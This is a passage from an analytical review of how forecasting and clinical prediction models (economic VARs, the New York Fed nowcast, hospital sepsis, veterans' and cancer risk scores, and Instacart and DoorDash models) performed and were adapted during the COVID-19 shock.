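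An alarm based on predictions also misses changes in outcomes that the model's inputs don't reflect. Suppose a new treatment halves the death rate among patients who arrive in the same condition as before. The model receives the same inputs and produces the same predictions, so the alarm doesn't go off, although every predicted risk is now about twice as high as it should be. Better treatment was probably one reason why the New York score went wrong, and a hospital can detect that kind of change only by waiting to see how many patients die.

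## Economic forecasts and whether to learn from extreme months

Most of the hospital models could not learn fast enough to help in the first wave. Economic forecasting models received data on the 2020 collapse within weeks, but the movements were so large that learning from them could make later forecasts worse.

### How a vector autoregression learns

A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several economic series at once, using the recent past of all of them to predict each one. If the only series were unemployment and consumer spending, and the model looked back one month, its equation for unemployment would be

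unemployment = c + a × last month's unemployment + b × last month's spending + error

Spending would have an equation of the same form. In the basic method, economists choose the coefficients a, b and c that minimize the sum of squared errors over past data. Models in real use are much larger. Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, used one with 11 series and six months of history. It has 67 coefficients in each equation, or 737 in total, and they had fewer than 700 months of data to estimate them. They therefore built in an assumption that each series tends to stay where it is. The data must outweigh this assumption to move a coefficient.

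Squaring the errors gives extreme months enormous influence. Lenza and Primiceri (2020) point out in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020* that US unemployment rose by about 10 percentage points in April 2020, roughly 100 times its typical monthly change. An error 100 times the usual size counts as much as 10,000 ordinary errors, or more than 800 years of ordinary months.

A small example shows what this can do. Suppose a model predicts the change in unemployment from the previous month's change. In the past, changes of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 points were each followed by a change half as large in the same direction, so the slope is 0.5. Now add one extreme case, a rise of 10 points followed by a fall of 1.5. With x for the earlier change, y for the later one and bars for averages, the slope becomes

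Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = −12.45 / 83.43 = −0.15

After an ordinary rise of 0.2 points, the old model forecast a further rise of 0.1, and the new one forecasts a slight fall. More ordinary data barely help. If each of the five ordinary cases had occurred 100 times, which would take more than 40 years, the slope would still be −0.09. (The 10-point rise would also enter the data as an outcome, paired with the month before it. The example leaves this out.)

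Schorfheide and Song explain that whether the new slope is a mistake depends on what kind of event the pandemic was. If it was a huge shock to an economy that otherwise worked as before, the extreme months distort the coefficients. If it changed how the economy works, the model should learn from those months and perhaps discount older data. In the spring of 2020, nobody could tell which was true.

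The distortion also appears in real models. Lenza and Primiceri fitted a VAR to 378 months of American data ending in May 2020. When they treated the last three months like any others, the model's predicted response to a rise in unemployment exploded instead of fading. Cascaldi-Garcia (2022) found in *Pandemic Priors* that six extreme months, about 1 per cent of the sample, noticeably changed the coefficients for spending, industrial production, employment and unemployment, but hardly changed those for share prices and consumer prices. In March 2022, the model that treated the six months as ordinary forecast that unemployment would start rising almost immediately, while a version with a separate adjustment for each extreme month forecast about eight months of decline.

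### Updating the state and updating the relations

An economic model can take in new data in two ways. It can update its estimate of the economy's current state, such as how far employment is below normal. It can also update the relations it has learned, such as how quickly employment usually recovers. In a model with one series, the forecast for h months ahead is

future gap = πʰ × current gap

Suppose employment is 10 per cent below normal and π is 0.9. The forecast for a year ahead is a gap of 2.8 per cent, because 0.9¹² is 0.28. If new data show that the current gap is only 5 per cent, the model updates its state and the forecast falls to 1.4 per cent. If the model instead re-estimates π as 0.98, the forecast rises to 7.8 per cent, although the current gap is still 10 per cent. If π comes out at 1.02, the model forecasts that the gap will grow to 12.7 per cent in a year and keep growing,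 which is the kind of explosion that Lenza and Primiceri saw.

A static model with fresh inputs updates only the state, while retraining and online adaptation update the relations. The Kalman filter can do either, depending on how people set it up. In the French electricity test, it updated the relations by changing the multiplier on each effect. Schorfheide and Song used it to update the state by estimating monthly values of series such as GDP, which statisticians publish only quarterly.

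Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022) explain in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* that an extreme month can distort forecasts even if economists exclude it when estimating the model's coefficients, because the next forecast still starts from that month's data. If the shock is about to reverse, the forecast will carry too much of it forward.

### Leaving out the extreme months

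Schorfheide and Song published forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021. They kept the coefficients at their January 2020 values and updated only the state. They couldn't use hindsight because they published as events unfolded, so their forecasts are stronger evidence than most backtests.

The first results were poor. At the end of April, the model forecast that GDP would fall by 2.8 per cent in the second quarter, but it fell by 9.4 per cent. The model forecast average unemployment of 5.2 per cent, but the actual figure was 13.1 per cent. A month later, when its data included April, it was far too pessimistic. It forecast that GDP would stay 15 to 20 per cent below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, because recessions in its training data had lasted a long time. But GDP had returned to its pre-pandemic level by then.

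Learning from the extreme months would have roughly doubled the error in the May forecast, which was already badly wrong. When Schorfheide and Song re-estimated the coefficients on all the data, the central forecast for GDP fell to more than 40 per cent below its December 2019 level by the end of 2020. With fixed coefficients, the forecast's lowest point was about 20 per cent below that level.

People did better than either version in those months. The median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists, was for a deeper fall in April and a much faster recovery. Its participants had a week or two more to gather information and could use their own judgement. *Forecasting in the Absence of Precedent* (Ho, 2021), a review of forecasting methods in the pandemic, likewise found that economists relied more on information from outside their models.

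From July 2020, the fixed model generally did as well as the survey or better. That month it forecast that GDP would return to its pre-pandemic level in the second half of 2021, which was about right, while the survey's median forecast was 3 to 5 per cent lower. But unemployment fell faster than in the model's July forecast, and both the model and the survey missed the rise in inflation in 2021.

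By January 2021, the central forecasts differed little whether the coefficients came from all the data, from data up to January 2020, or from everything except March to June 2020. Schorfheide and Song recommend excluding only those four months in future, since the model can then learn from the later part of the pandemic. Their results show that learning from the extreme months made forecasts much worse in May 2020, but don't show that this effect lasted. The models in the French electricity test had much more to learn from, because new figures arrived daily and the pattern behind them lasted for weeks.

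Freezing the coefficients was also less useful for estimating the present than for forecasting a year ahead. A nowcast is an estimate of GDP growth in the current quarter, made before the official figure comes out. In *Nowcasting 'True' Monthly US GDP During the Pandemic*, Koop, McIntyre and colleagues (2021) compared 12 approaches, half of which kept the coefficients estimated from data up to the end of 2019. None gave better central estimates than their original, simple model. They argue that its sensitivity to extreme data, usually considered a weakness, helped because the model reacted confidently to the collapse. Errors in π probably also matter less for a nowcast, because it doesn't require raising π to a high power.

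### Larger shocks instead of new relations

Lenza and Primiceri proposed keeping the extreme months but telling the model that shocks were temporarily larger. They changed the standard VAR by adding one factor, sₜ:

yₜ = C + B₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Bₚyₜ₋ₚ + sₜεₜ

Here yₜ contains all the series in month t, the Bs contain the coefficients on the p previous months, and εₜ is a shock of ordinary size. Before March 2020, sₜ is 1. It takes a separate value, estimated from the data, in each of March, April and May, then declines gradually towards 1. Dividing the equation by sₜ turns it into an ordinary regression in which a month with large shocks has little weight.

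| Month in 2020 | Estimated sₜ | Weight compared with an ordinary month |
|---|---|---|
| March | 17 | 1/289 |
| April | 70 | 1/4,900 |
| May | 20 | 1/400 |

In the example with 500 ordinary cases, giving the extreme case May's weight of 1/400 brings the slope back from −0.09 to 0.48.

With weights this small, the coefficients are nearly the same as if the three months were missing. Lenza and Primiceri therefore accept dropping the months to estimate coefficients, but they object to dropping them when stating how uncertain a forecast is. A model fitted without them treats next month's shocks as likely to be as small as those of the previous thirty years, so its range of likely outcomes is too narrow. In their test, a VAR fitted without the three months gave forecasts of consumer spending that they considered too precise.

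They had to guess how quickly the uncertainty would fade, because their data ended in May 2020. They assumed that the excess in sₜ would shrink by about 20 per cent a month, so that sₜ would fall from 20 in May to about 6 in November and 2.3 in May 2021. Schorfheide and Song later added the same device to their own model and used the data to help estimate the rate. The central forecasts hardly changed, but the ranges for GDP in 2021 looked unreasonably wide in hindsight.

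Neither side clearly wins this argument. Schorfheide and Song's narrower ranges, meant to contain the outcome 90 per cent of the time, missed the fall in unemployment after July 2020 and the level of consumer spending in the spring of 2021. Seventeen overlapping forecasts are too few to establish how wide the ranges should have been. Lenza and Primiceri softened their claim from "vastly underestimates uncertainty" to "may underestimate uncertainty" in the published version of *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022).

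Both methods need a person to say when the extreme period began. Carriero and colleagues instead built a model that looks for outliers itself. Each series can have an occasional month in which its shocks are 2 to 20 times their usual size, with no effect on later months. The model also allows smaller surprises to happen fairly often and the general level of volatility to drift. Using data up to April 2020, a standard model forecast that American employment would change in May at an annual rate of −136 per cent, a loss of about 11 per cent of all jobs in one month. The outlier model's forecast was −20 per cent, or under 2 per cent in the month. (Employment in fact rose.)

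Most of this improvement came from letting volatility vary, since a model with changing volatility but no outliers forecast −18 per cent. The outlier feature mainly improved the estimates of uncertainty, because the model could treat most of April's turmoil as temporary. From 1975 to 2017, it made forecasts only modestly more accurate. Carriero and colleagues also tried treating extreme values as missing, both when fitting the model and in the data that forecasts start from. The probabilities from that version fitted the pandemic year far worse than those from the outlier model.

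Another approach is to explain the extreme months instead of giving them less weight. Ng (2021), in *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations after COVID-19*, treats the pandemic as a new kind of shock and uses COVID-19 indicators to remove its effects from the data before fitting the model.

### The suspension of the New York Fed's Staff Nowcast

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York faced the same problem in a model the public was using. Its Staff Nowcast, launched in April 2016, estimated American GDP growth every week. In the model, a few hidden factors drive dozens of economic series, and the GDP estimate is revised whenever a new figure differs from the model's forecast for it.

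The original version reacted quickly in 2020. After the jobs report in early May, its estimate for the second quarter fell within a week from −9.33 to −31.22 per cent at an annual rate, according to ForexLive's *NY Fed Nowcast plunges to -31.22% after jobs report*. The first official figure, published at the end of July, was −32.9 per cent.

The bank nevertheless suspended the nowcast in September 2021, a year and a half after the first shock. According to MNI's *NY Fed Nowcast Report Suspension*, the bank cited "the uncertainty around the pandemic and the consequent volatility in the data" and promised to improve its methods. McGeever, a Reuters columnist, observed that autumn that other major institutions had not done the same. The bank had already stopped regularly updating its estimates of the natural rate of interest in November 2020. It blamed the extraordinary volatility of GDP for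 that suspension, which lasted until May 2023 (New York Fed, 2023).

Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, are more specific about the nowcast. They write that the fluctuations made it hard to estimate the model. The old version learned from the latest 15 years of data, so the extreme months would have stayed in its training window until 2035. The bank relaunched the nowcast on 8 September 2023 with these main changes:

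- Volatility can change over time, and the model can treat single extreme values as outliers.
- A separate COVID factor, active only from March to September 2020, absorbs movements that many series shared in those months.
- The model learns from all data since 1985 and allows for a slow change in long-run growth.
- Each estimate comes with a range of likely values.

The COVID factor treats the pandemic as a break with set start and end dates. The new version also separates the two kinds of updating, revising the state every Friday but re-estimating the relations only once a quarter. Revising the relations and changing which values count as outliers together caused 19 per cent of the nowcast's movement in 2021 and 2022, compared with 6 per cent from 2017 to 2019.

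Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed what the new version would have estimated in 2020. Its nowcast for the second quarter fell to −143.1 per cent after the April jobs figures, but recovered to −36.6 per cent by the end, close to the official figure. Re-estimating the relations seems to have helped in July, when the nowcast for the third quarter fell from 51 to 27 per cent. The official figure was 33.1 per cent.

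Liberty Street Economics, the bank's blog, seems generous in calling this performance evidence of the model's flexibility. In early May the new version was wrong by about 110 points, while the old one had come within two points of the official figure using the same jobs report. The old version may have been lucky that week, but the new one benefited from a COVID factor that nobody could have designed by then. Its stated uncertainty was also far too low. After the April re-estimation, the range meant to contain the true figure half the time was only about 4.5 points wide.

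The two versions are similarly accurate in calm times. For final nowcasts from 2006 to 2019, the average squared error was 1.3 for the new version and 1.5 for the old. The bank published no such comparison for the years after 2019, so it is unclear how much the redesign improved accuracy when the data were volatile. The New York Fed's Applied Macroeconomics & Econometrics Center (AMEC) was still publishing the relaunched nowcast in August 2026.

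### How far this applies to machine learning

Many machine-learning models also learn by reducing squared errors, and extreme cases can dominate them in the same way. In a linear model trained in small steps, each case changes a coefficient in proportion to the error multiplied by the input. If both are 100 times their usual size, the change is 10,000 times as large. Engineers often limit the size of each step, which protects the model much as Lenza and Primiceri's weights do. Models of sales or deliveries are probably the closest parallel, and the delivery company DoorDash also had to decide what to do with its older data.

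The parallel is weaker for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. A death in hospital counts as one death in any month, so no single outcome can be 100 times its normal size. Extreme cases also affect decision trees less than a VAR, because a simple tree predicts the average outcome of similar past cases. An extreme case therefore mainly affects predictions for similar cases, whereas in a linear model it can change the forecast for every month.

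Machine-learning systems also usually have far more data than the few hundred months available to economists. A shop with millions of transactions from April 2020 can learn in detail how customers behaved during a lockdown. But all those transactions come from the same lockdown, so they provide little evidence about which new habits will last or how customers will behave in a different crisis.

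## Hospital models observed in use

Many hospitals were already using prediction models when the pandemic began, and several research groups later examined how those models had performed. The models were static, so these studies mostly describe what happens when nobody adapts a model, though one hospital switched its model off. Health systems were using three of the models to guide care at the time: one for sepsis, one for veterans and one for cancer patients. The evidence on other models is less direct. For example, one ran without doctors seeing its predictions, and one study tested a model on past data.

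### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, intended as the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee overseeing such models at the university's hospital, explains that the hospital sends an alert at a score of 6. Many other hospitals use 5 or 6. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, a patient who just reaches 6 has a 94 per cent chance of not developing sepsis in that time, so staff get many false alarms in ordinary months too.

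Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table gives daily figures for selected weeks. The last column shows how many alerts there would have been if the share of patients with an alert had stayed at 9.4 per cent, its level three weeks before the first case.

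| Start of week, relative to first case | Patients | Alerts | Share of patients with an alert | Alerts at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% | 953 |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% | 922 |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% | 806 |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% | 644 |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% | 622 |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% | 607 |
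| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% | 613 |

Three weeks after the first Covid-19 case, the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients than three weeks before it, but 43 per cent more alerts. At the earlier rate of alerts per patient, they would have had about 622 alerts a day instead of 1,363.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many patients who were unlikely to set off an alert, but this can explain only part of the difference. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the daily number of alerts would have stayed at 953. Cancellations therefore account for at most 331 of the 741 extra alerts. The other 410 or more must have come from patients who were sicker than usual, or at least whom the model scored as sicker.

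The weekly figures fit this explanation. In the two weeks after the first case, the number of patients fell by 30 per cent and alerts rose by only 13 per cent. Over the next three weeks, the number of patients fell by another 5 per cent while alerts rose by 44 per cent. The hospitals seem to have emptied first and then filled some of their beds with COVID-19 patients. The share of patients with an alert generally rose in the larger hospitals but varied more among the smaller ones.

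### Why Michigan paused the alerts

The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported that alerts had risen to levels that, in Singh's words, "felt untenable". New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022) dates the discovery of the overload to "months into the pandemic", but Wong and colleagues' dates show that the hospital acted within weeks. It could act that quickly because the nurses noticed the overload without waiting for outcome data. The simulated updating program for the New York survival score needed outcome data and could not have acted before June.

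Finlayson and colleagues, in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and attribute them to changes in the patients' demographic characteristics. They add that the pandemic "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". The two explanations differ because the model's probabilities could still be right for each patient if only the mix of patients changed (covariate shift), but were wrong if a fever now often meant COVID-19 instead of bacterial sepsis (concept drift).

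We can't tell from the alert counts which explanation is right, because Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. The extra alerts may well have been correct. In a study they cite, more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Wong and colleagues also point out that even accurate alerts might not have helped, since many hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis.

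Alerts can become unmanageable even if their accuracy doesn't change. If 15 per cent of alerts were correct both before and after the change, then three weeks after the first case staff would receive 204 correct alerts a day instead of 143, and 1,159 false ones instead of 810. Nurses would have good reason to complain, even though the model was identifying more sick patients. Singh told the University of Michigan that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts.

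An automatic system could have reduced the workload without waiting for diagnoses by raising the threshold until alerts returned to their usual number. That would have been sensible if the extra alerts were false, but if they were correct, the system would have silenced warnings about very sick people just when there were more of them. Pausing the alerts carried the same risk for every patient with sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not compare patients' outcomes before and after the pause, or between Michigan and other hospitals, so their study doesn't show whether the pause did any harm.

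### The veterans' risk score

The Care Assessment Needs score ranks American veterans by their risk of being admitted to hospital or dying within 90 days. The Veterans Health Administration calculates it every week for more than 5 million people in primary care. The version in use for most of the period was a logistic regression fitted to data from 2016 and introduced in January 2019. It converts each person's estimated probability into a percentile from 0 to 99, and several offices treat a score of 90 or more as high risk.

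Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, used the original coefficients to recalculate scores for 7.2 million veterans. They took the last score of each year from 2016 to 2020 and checked whether each person had gone into hospital or died by the following March. Among veterans with a score of 90 or more, the share who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3 per cent for the 2016 scores to 14.3 per cent for the 2020 scores. Among people who did neither, the share whom the model wrongly flagged rose from 8.5 to 8.8 per cent. This increase amounted to 18,288 additional false positives, about 4 per cent of the roughly 470,000 in the last year.

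AUROC stayed stable, and the reason becomes clear from the way the score works. Because it is a percentile, the model flags about 10 per cent of veterans every year, however many of them fall ill. The share of flagged people who have the outcome is therefore

precision = share of outcomes caught × share of all veterans with the outcome / 0.10

The model caught about 48 per cent of outcomes in both 2016 and 2020, but the share of veterans who had an outcome fell from 3.76 to 2.97 per cent. That drop alone would have lowered precision from 18.2 to 14.4 per cent, which is nearly all of the decline. Even if a perfect model had put everyone who later had the outcome in the top tenth, its precision would have fallen from 37.6 to 29.7 per cent.

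This also suggests why removing inputs didn't help. Kolla and colleagues identified 19 inputs whose distribution had changed, including office visits, telephone consultations, hospital stays and blood tests. They refitted the model to the 2016 data without these inputs, and its performance declined just as much. They also retrained the full model on data from 2018 and 2019, but don't report that version's results in the main article. Retraining could have raised precision only by improving the ranking. Recalibration that keeps people in the same order can't change anyone's percentile, and Kolla and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit this score. But they found that the underlying probabilities had become inaccurate for the people at highest risk, which would matter to anyone who used them directly.

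The timing of the decline also casts doubt on the view that the pandemic caused it. Most of the decline occurred between the scores of December 2018, when precision was about 18.4 per cent, and those of December 2019, when it was 15.7 per cent. The inputs for the December 2019 scores predate the pandemic. Their outcome period ended in March 2020, and American hospitals began to empty only around the middle of that month. Even if admissions halved in the last two of the 13 weeks, the total would fall by about 8 per cent, but the share of veterans with the outcome fell by about 20 per cent. Kolla and colleagues mention better data and new diagnostic criteria among the general reasons why recorded outcomes can become rarer, and something similar may have happened here. Their study is therefore weaker evidence about sudden shocks than it first appears.

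The share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit, one of the administration's quality measures, barely changed between 2018 (2.9 per cent) and 2020 (2.8 per cent). But among those who received a visit, the share who neither went into hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61 to 69 per cent. Ravi Parikh, a co-author of the study, warns in HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI* that a stable figure like this could mislead policymakers, because the people it describes have changed. Parikh also notes that palliative care can benefit people who aren't about to die, so these visits were not necessarily wasted.

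### A cancer model and the missing blood tests

At the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics, a model using boosted decision trees estimates each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Since January 2019, an estimate of 10 per cent or more has prompted the doctor to consider discussing the patient's wishes for end-of-life care. Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, studied the model's scores for 237,336 appointments in 2019 and 2020. Before March 2020, the model flagged 58.8 per cent of the patients who died within 180 days. From June to December 2020, it flagged 42.3 per cent.

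The researchers suspected that the model was missing information because patients were avoiding clinics. The model uses laboratory results from the previous six months, and the share of appointments with no such results rose from 17.7 to 24.1 per cent. The average predicted risk was 1.5 per cent without recent tests and 14.0 per cent with them. In normal times, a cancer patient who has had no blood tests for six months is probably doing well, but in 2020 the patient may have stayed at home because of the pandemic.

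Missing tests probably explain only part of the decline, however. If patients who were going to die had lost their tests at the same rate as everyone else, and the model had never flagged anyone without tests, the share flagged would have fallen from 58.8 to about 54 per cent, not to 42.3. The effect would be larger if the sickest patients were the most likely to miss tests, but Parikh and colleagues do not report whether they were. Remote appointments also rose from almost none to 26.4 per cent of visits, but their average predicted risk was only slightly lower than that of in-person visits (10.3 compared with 11.2 per cent).

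Some of the decline may come from how the researchers chose patients. They compared people who appeared only before the pandemic with people who appeared only in its later months, using each person's first appointment in the period. The earlier group included patients who were already in treatment when the records began in January 2019. Most of the later group were presumably new to the clinics, and so less likely to have earlier test results there. When the researchers used a random appointment for each patient instead, the decline was smaller but still substantial, with the model flagging 71.5 per cent before the pandemic and 59.8 per cent later.

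*Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the journal version, also reports in its abstract that calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline. The preprint's figures suggest how this is possible. The average predicted risk fell from 13.2 to 11.0 per cent, but the actual death rate also fell, from 7.4 to 6.4 per cent, so the model overestimated risk by a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8 in both periods. Because scores were lower overall, fewer patients reached the fixed threshold of 10 per cent. A program that updated the model only when its calibration worsened might therefore have left it unchanged. Lowering the threshold would have identified more of the patients who died, but also prompted more conversations with patients who were not close to death.

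Retraining on patients seen in June 2020 would have had to wait until December, when their 180-day outcomes were complete. By then the scores had begun to return to normal without any change to the model, presumably because patients were having routine tests again. A version retrained on the summer's data might have learned to treat missing tests as less reassuring just as they were becoming more reassuring again. Hospitals could have acted sooner by warning doctors that the scores might be unreliable during such a disruption, as Parikh recommends in the HMP Global Learning Network interview.

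Parikh and a colleague write in their article for New America that missed conversations often lead to unnecessary treatment, more time in hospital and a worse quality of life. The decline could therefore plausibly have caused harm. But the study measured which patients the model flagged, not how many conversations took place or how patients fared afterwards. Doctors can also start these conversations without a prompt.

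### Fixed models that held up

In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (2023), Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues followed a model at Amsterdam University Medical Centers that predicts whether a blood culture will find bacteria. Doctors order many cultures that find nothing, and contaminated samples can lead to needless antibiotics. The model uses age, sex, vital signs and routine blood tests to identify patients who could probably do without a culture. Its developers had not trained it on COVID-19 patients, who accounted for 328 of the 3,035 visits between October 2021 and September 2022.

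The model's average AUROC over the year was 0.78, in line with the 0.75 to 0.81 of earlier tests. Schinkel and colleagues plotted the results each month on control charts, which show whether a value lies outside the range expected from ordinary variation. All the measures of performance stayed within their expected ranges, although the share of patients admitted to hospital fell below its range as the hospital relaxed its COVID-19 rules. Cultures were positive in 13.4 per cent of visits, compared with 11.5 per cent in the training data, but this difference does not seem to have harmed the model's performance either.

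The result shows that a model does not always need an update when a new disease appears. This may be because the signs of bacteria in the blood stayed much the same, even though some patients had fever for another reason. But the study began a year and a half after the first shock, so it provides no evidence about the spring of 2020. The monthly figures are also imprecise. With about 34 positive cultures a month, chance would typically move the AUROC by about 0.05 in either direction, and the monthly values ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. The charts could have shown a collapse, but not a modest decline. Schinkel and colleagues caution that the model might not stay stable if the share of positive cultures changed quickly.

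*Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) reports on another hospital model that did slightly better during the pandemic than before it. The model predicts which patients will develop an infection in hospital with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. Its monthly AUROC was generally higher in the COVID-19 period, except in April 2020, when there were few cases. The researchers suggest that the task had become easier. Stricter hygiene probably prevented many infections caught from others in the hospital. More of the remaining cases would then be people who already carried the bacterium, and the model could predict those cases from susceptibility alone, without also having to predict exposure.

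*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) allows a comparison with the Epic alerts, although it was a test on past data. The researchers trained separate models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at each of two German hospitals on data from 2018 or earlier, then tested them on later patients, up to 2021. AUROC did not differ significantly between years, and the researchers found no surge in alerts during the pandemic. Calibration changed for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to noticeably alter the models' net benefit.

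Unlike the Epic model, each German hospital's model was trained on that hospital's own patients. The German hospitals may also have had fewer COVID-19 patients for their size, and one of them specialises in heart disease and diabetes. Comparing whole years can also hide a short surge. If alerts doubled for six weeks and were normal for the rest of the year, the annual rate would rise by only about 12 per cent. The American figures cover single weeks around the first cases, where a sudden change is easiest to see.

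### The missing comparison with an adaptive model

None of these studies ran an adaptive model on the same patients. When a fixed model's results get worse, some of the decline may come from outdated parameters, which adaptation could correct. The rest may come from a harder task or missing information, which would also affect an updated model. For the veterans' score, the falling number of outcomes accounts for almost all of the lost precision. For the cancer model, updating could have changed how much weight the model gave to missing tests, but it could not have supplied their results.

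The same problem arises when results improve. If the hospital with the infection model had switched on automatic updates in March 2020, the model's AUROC might have risen just as it did without them, and people would probably have credited the updates.

Many of the researchers nevertheless recommend adaptation. Kolla and colleagues call for regular monitoring and adaptation, and Parikh and colleagues recommend considering retraining on data from the pandemic. Schinkel and colleagues suggest that static models may be less robust than models that keep learning, although their own static model showed no measurable decline. These proposals are reasonable, but the observed declines suggest only that a model needed attention and don't show that retraining would have worked. The article for New America goes further by citing an adaptive system that Greece used in 2020 to decide which travellers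 to test for COVID-19 at its borders. The system found infected people without symptoms better than random testing did. But random testing is a much weaker comparison than a good fixed model with fresh inputs, so this result doesn't show how much the learning contributed.

Hospitals could make the missing comparison between fixed and updated models with little risk to patients. The Amsterdam model ran in the background for a year, making predictions from live data that doctors did not see. A hospital could run a fixed and an updated version side by side in the same way, record every prediction before the outcome is known, and keep both running through the next sudden change. This would show which version was more accurate for the same patients and, if the updated version did better, how long that took. Finding out which is safer would require staff to act on the predictions. A hospital could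 randomly assign some wards to each version and compare deaths, treatment delays and false alarms.

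## Company accounts of retraining, and surveys

Companies could change their models more freely than hospitals could in 2020, and some published accounts of what they did. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, shortened its training window, while DoorDash, an American restaurant delivery company, lengthened its own. Both reported better results afterwards, but their measures were too different to compare.

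| | Instacart | DoorDash |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | Whether an item is in stock in a given shop | Number of orders in each area and half-hour |
| Old window | Several weeks | Eight weeks |
| New window | Up to ten days | One year |
| Company's measure before the change | 61% (93% before the pandemic) | 67% |
| Company's measure after the change | About 85% | 95% |

### Instacart's shorter window

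Instacart's customers order from local shops, and people working for Instacart collect the items from the shelves. The company can't see the shelves, so a model estimates the probability that each item is in stock. The model learns from the collectors' records of which items they found.

In March 2020, customers bought up toilet paper, hand sanitiser and eggs, and the estimates from Instacart's model became unreliable. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reports that a measure based on how many items collectors found fell from 93 to 61 per cent. Engineers retrained the model on at most ten days of data and adjusted its settings. They also had it score every item once an hour instead of every three hours, which gives the model fresher inputs but doesn't change its parameters. By June the measure had risen to about 85 per cent.

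Instacart's chief technology officer, Mark Schaaf, gives slightly different figures in the company's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*. He says the model used to look back over 30 days, and engineers cut this to a week or even three days. That period could be the span of data used to fit the model or the recent history it receives as input, so it is unclear how much of the change was retraining.

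It is also unclear how much of the fall to 61 per cent was due to the model. Schaaf reports that the share of ordered items found by collectors fell by nearly 30 per cent in early March. A drop of that size from 93 per cent would give about 65 per cent, so the measure may mostly have reflected empty shelves. In that case, it would have improved as shops restocked and limited how much each customer could buy, whatever Instacart did to its model.

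Instacart could also raise the measure without making the model more accurate, by offering fewer items. Suppose a shop lists 1,000 items, of which 700 have a 95 per cent chance of being in stock and 300 have a 60 per cent chance. If customers order all of them equally often, collectors find 84.5 per cent of what they look for. If Instacart hides every item with a chance below 80 per cent, collectors find 95 per cent, but customers can no longer order about 180 items that are on the shelves.

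Instacart hid some items in the spring of 2020 and later made thresholds for hiding items a standard tool. In *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic* (2023), Instacart explains that its models react slowly to abrupt shifts because they need many new observations. Staff can change the thresholds for a particular retailer, place or type of product while the model catches up. Like raising the alert threshold of a hospital model, this requires no retraining.

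### DoorDash's longer window

DoorDash uses its forecasts to offer drivers extra pay before an area runs short of them. Meals arrive late if a forecast is too low, and drivers wait with too few orders if it is too high. *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19* (Cai, 2020) describes how the company rebuilt one of its forecasting models, which uses boosted decision trees.

Engineers make the model forecast a chosen percentile of demand, instead of the average, by penalising errors in one direction more than in the other. For example, if forecasting one order too few is penalised three times as heavily as forecasting one too many, the best forecast is the level that demand stays below three-quarters of the time. Each day DoorDash calculates the share of its forecasts that were too high, giving more weight to busy areas and times, and checks whether this share falls within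 a target range.

DoorDash's old model, trained on eight weeks of data, severely underestimated demand when restrictions closed restaurants to indoor diners. Its performance then recovered somewhat before the company replaced it. A likely reason is that its inputs included demand on earlier days, so its forecasts rose when orders did.

In a three-week test at DoorDash, the old model was within the target range 67 per cent of the time and the new one 95 per cent. DoorDash calculates the measure daily, so these figures match 14 and 20 of the 21 days. The improvement is large, but it is a difference of only six days, and DoorDash had changed three things at once.

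1. The target. Engineers had set the old model to aim for the top of the range and then tuned it to forecast somewhat lower. They set the new one to aim for the middle.
2. The inputs. They replaced the date with the day of the week, and the time of day with the time to or from the nearest meal. They also removed several inputs that seemed to have no consistent effect.
3. The data. They trained the new model on the whole of the past year.

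Cai reports that the new inputs and the longer window each improved performance significantly, but gives no separate figures. The new target alone could matter a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the range is 20 percentage points wide and the daily result varies around its target with a standard deviation of 5 points. A model that aims for the middle would be within the range on 95 per cent of days, compared with only 69 per cent for one that aims 2.5 points below the top. DoorDash's results also varied less with the new model, so the target probably doesn't explain everything, but a jump from 67 to 95 per cent doesn't have to come from better training data.

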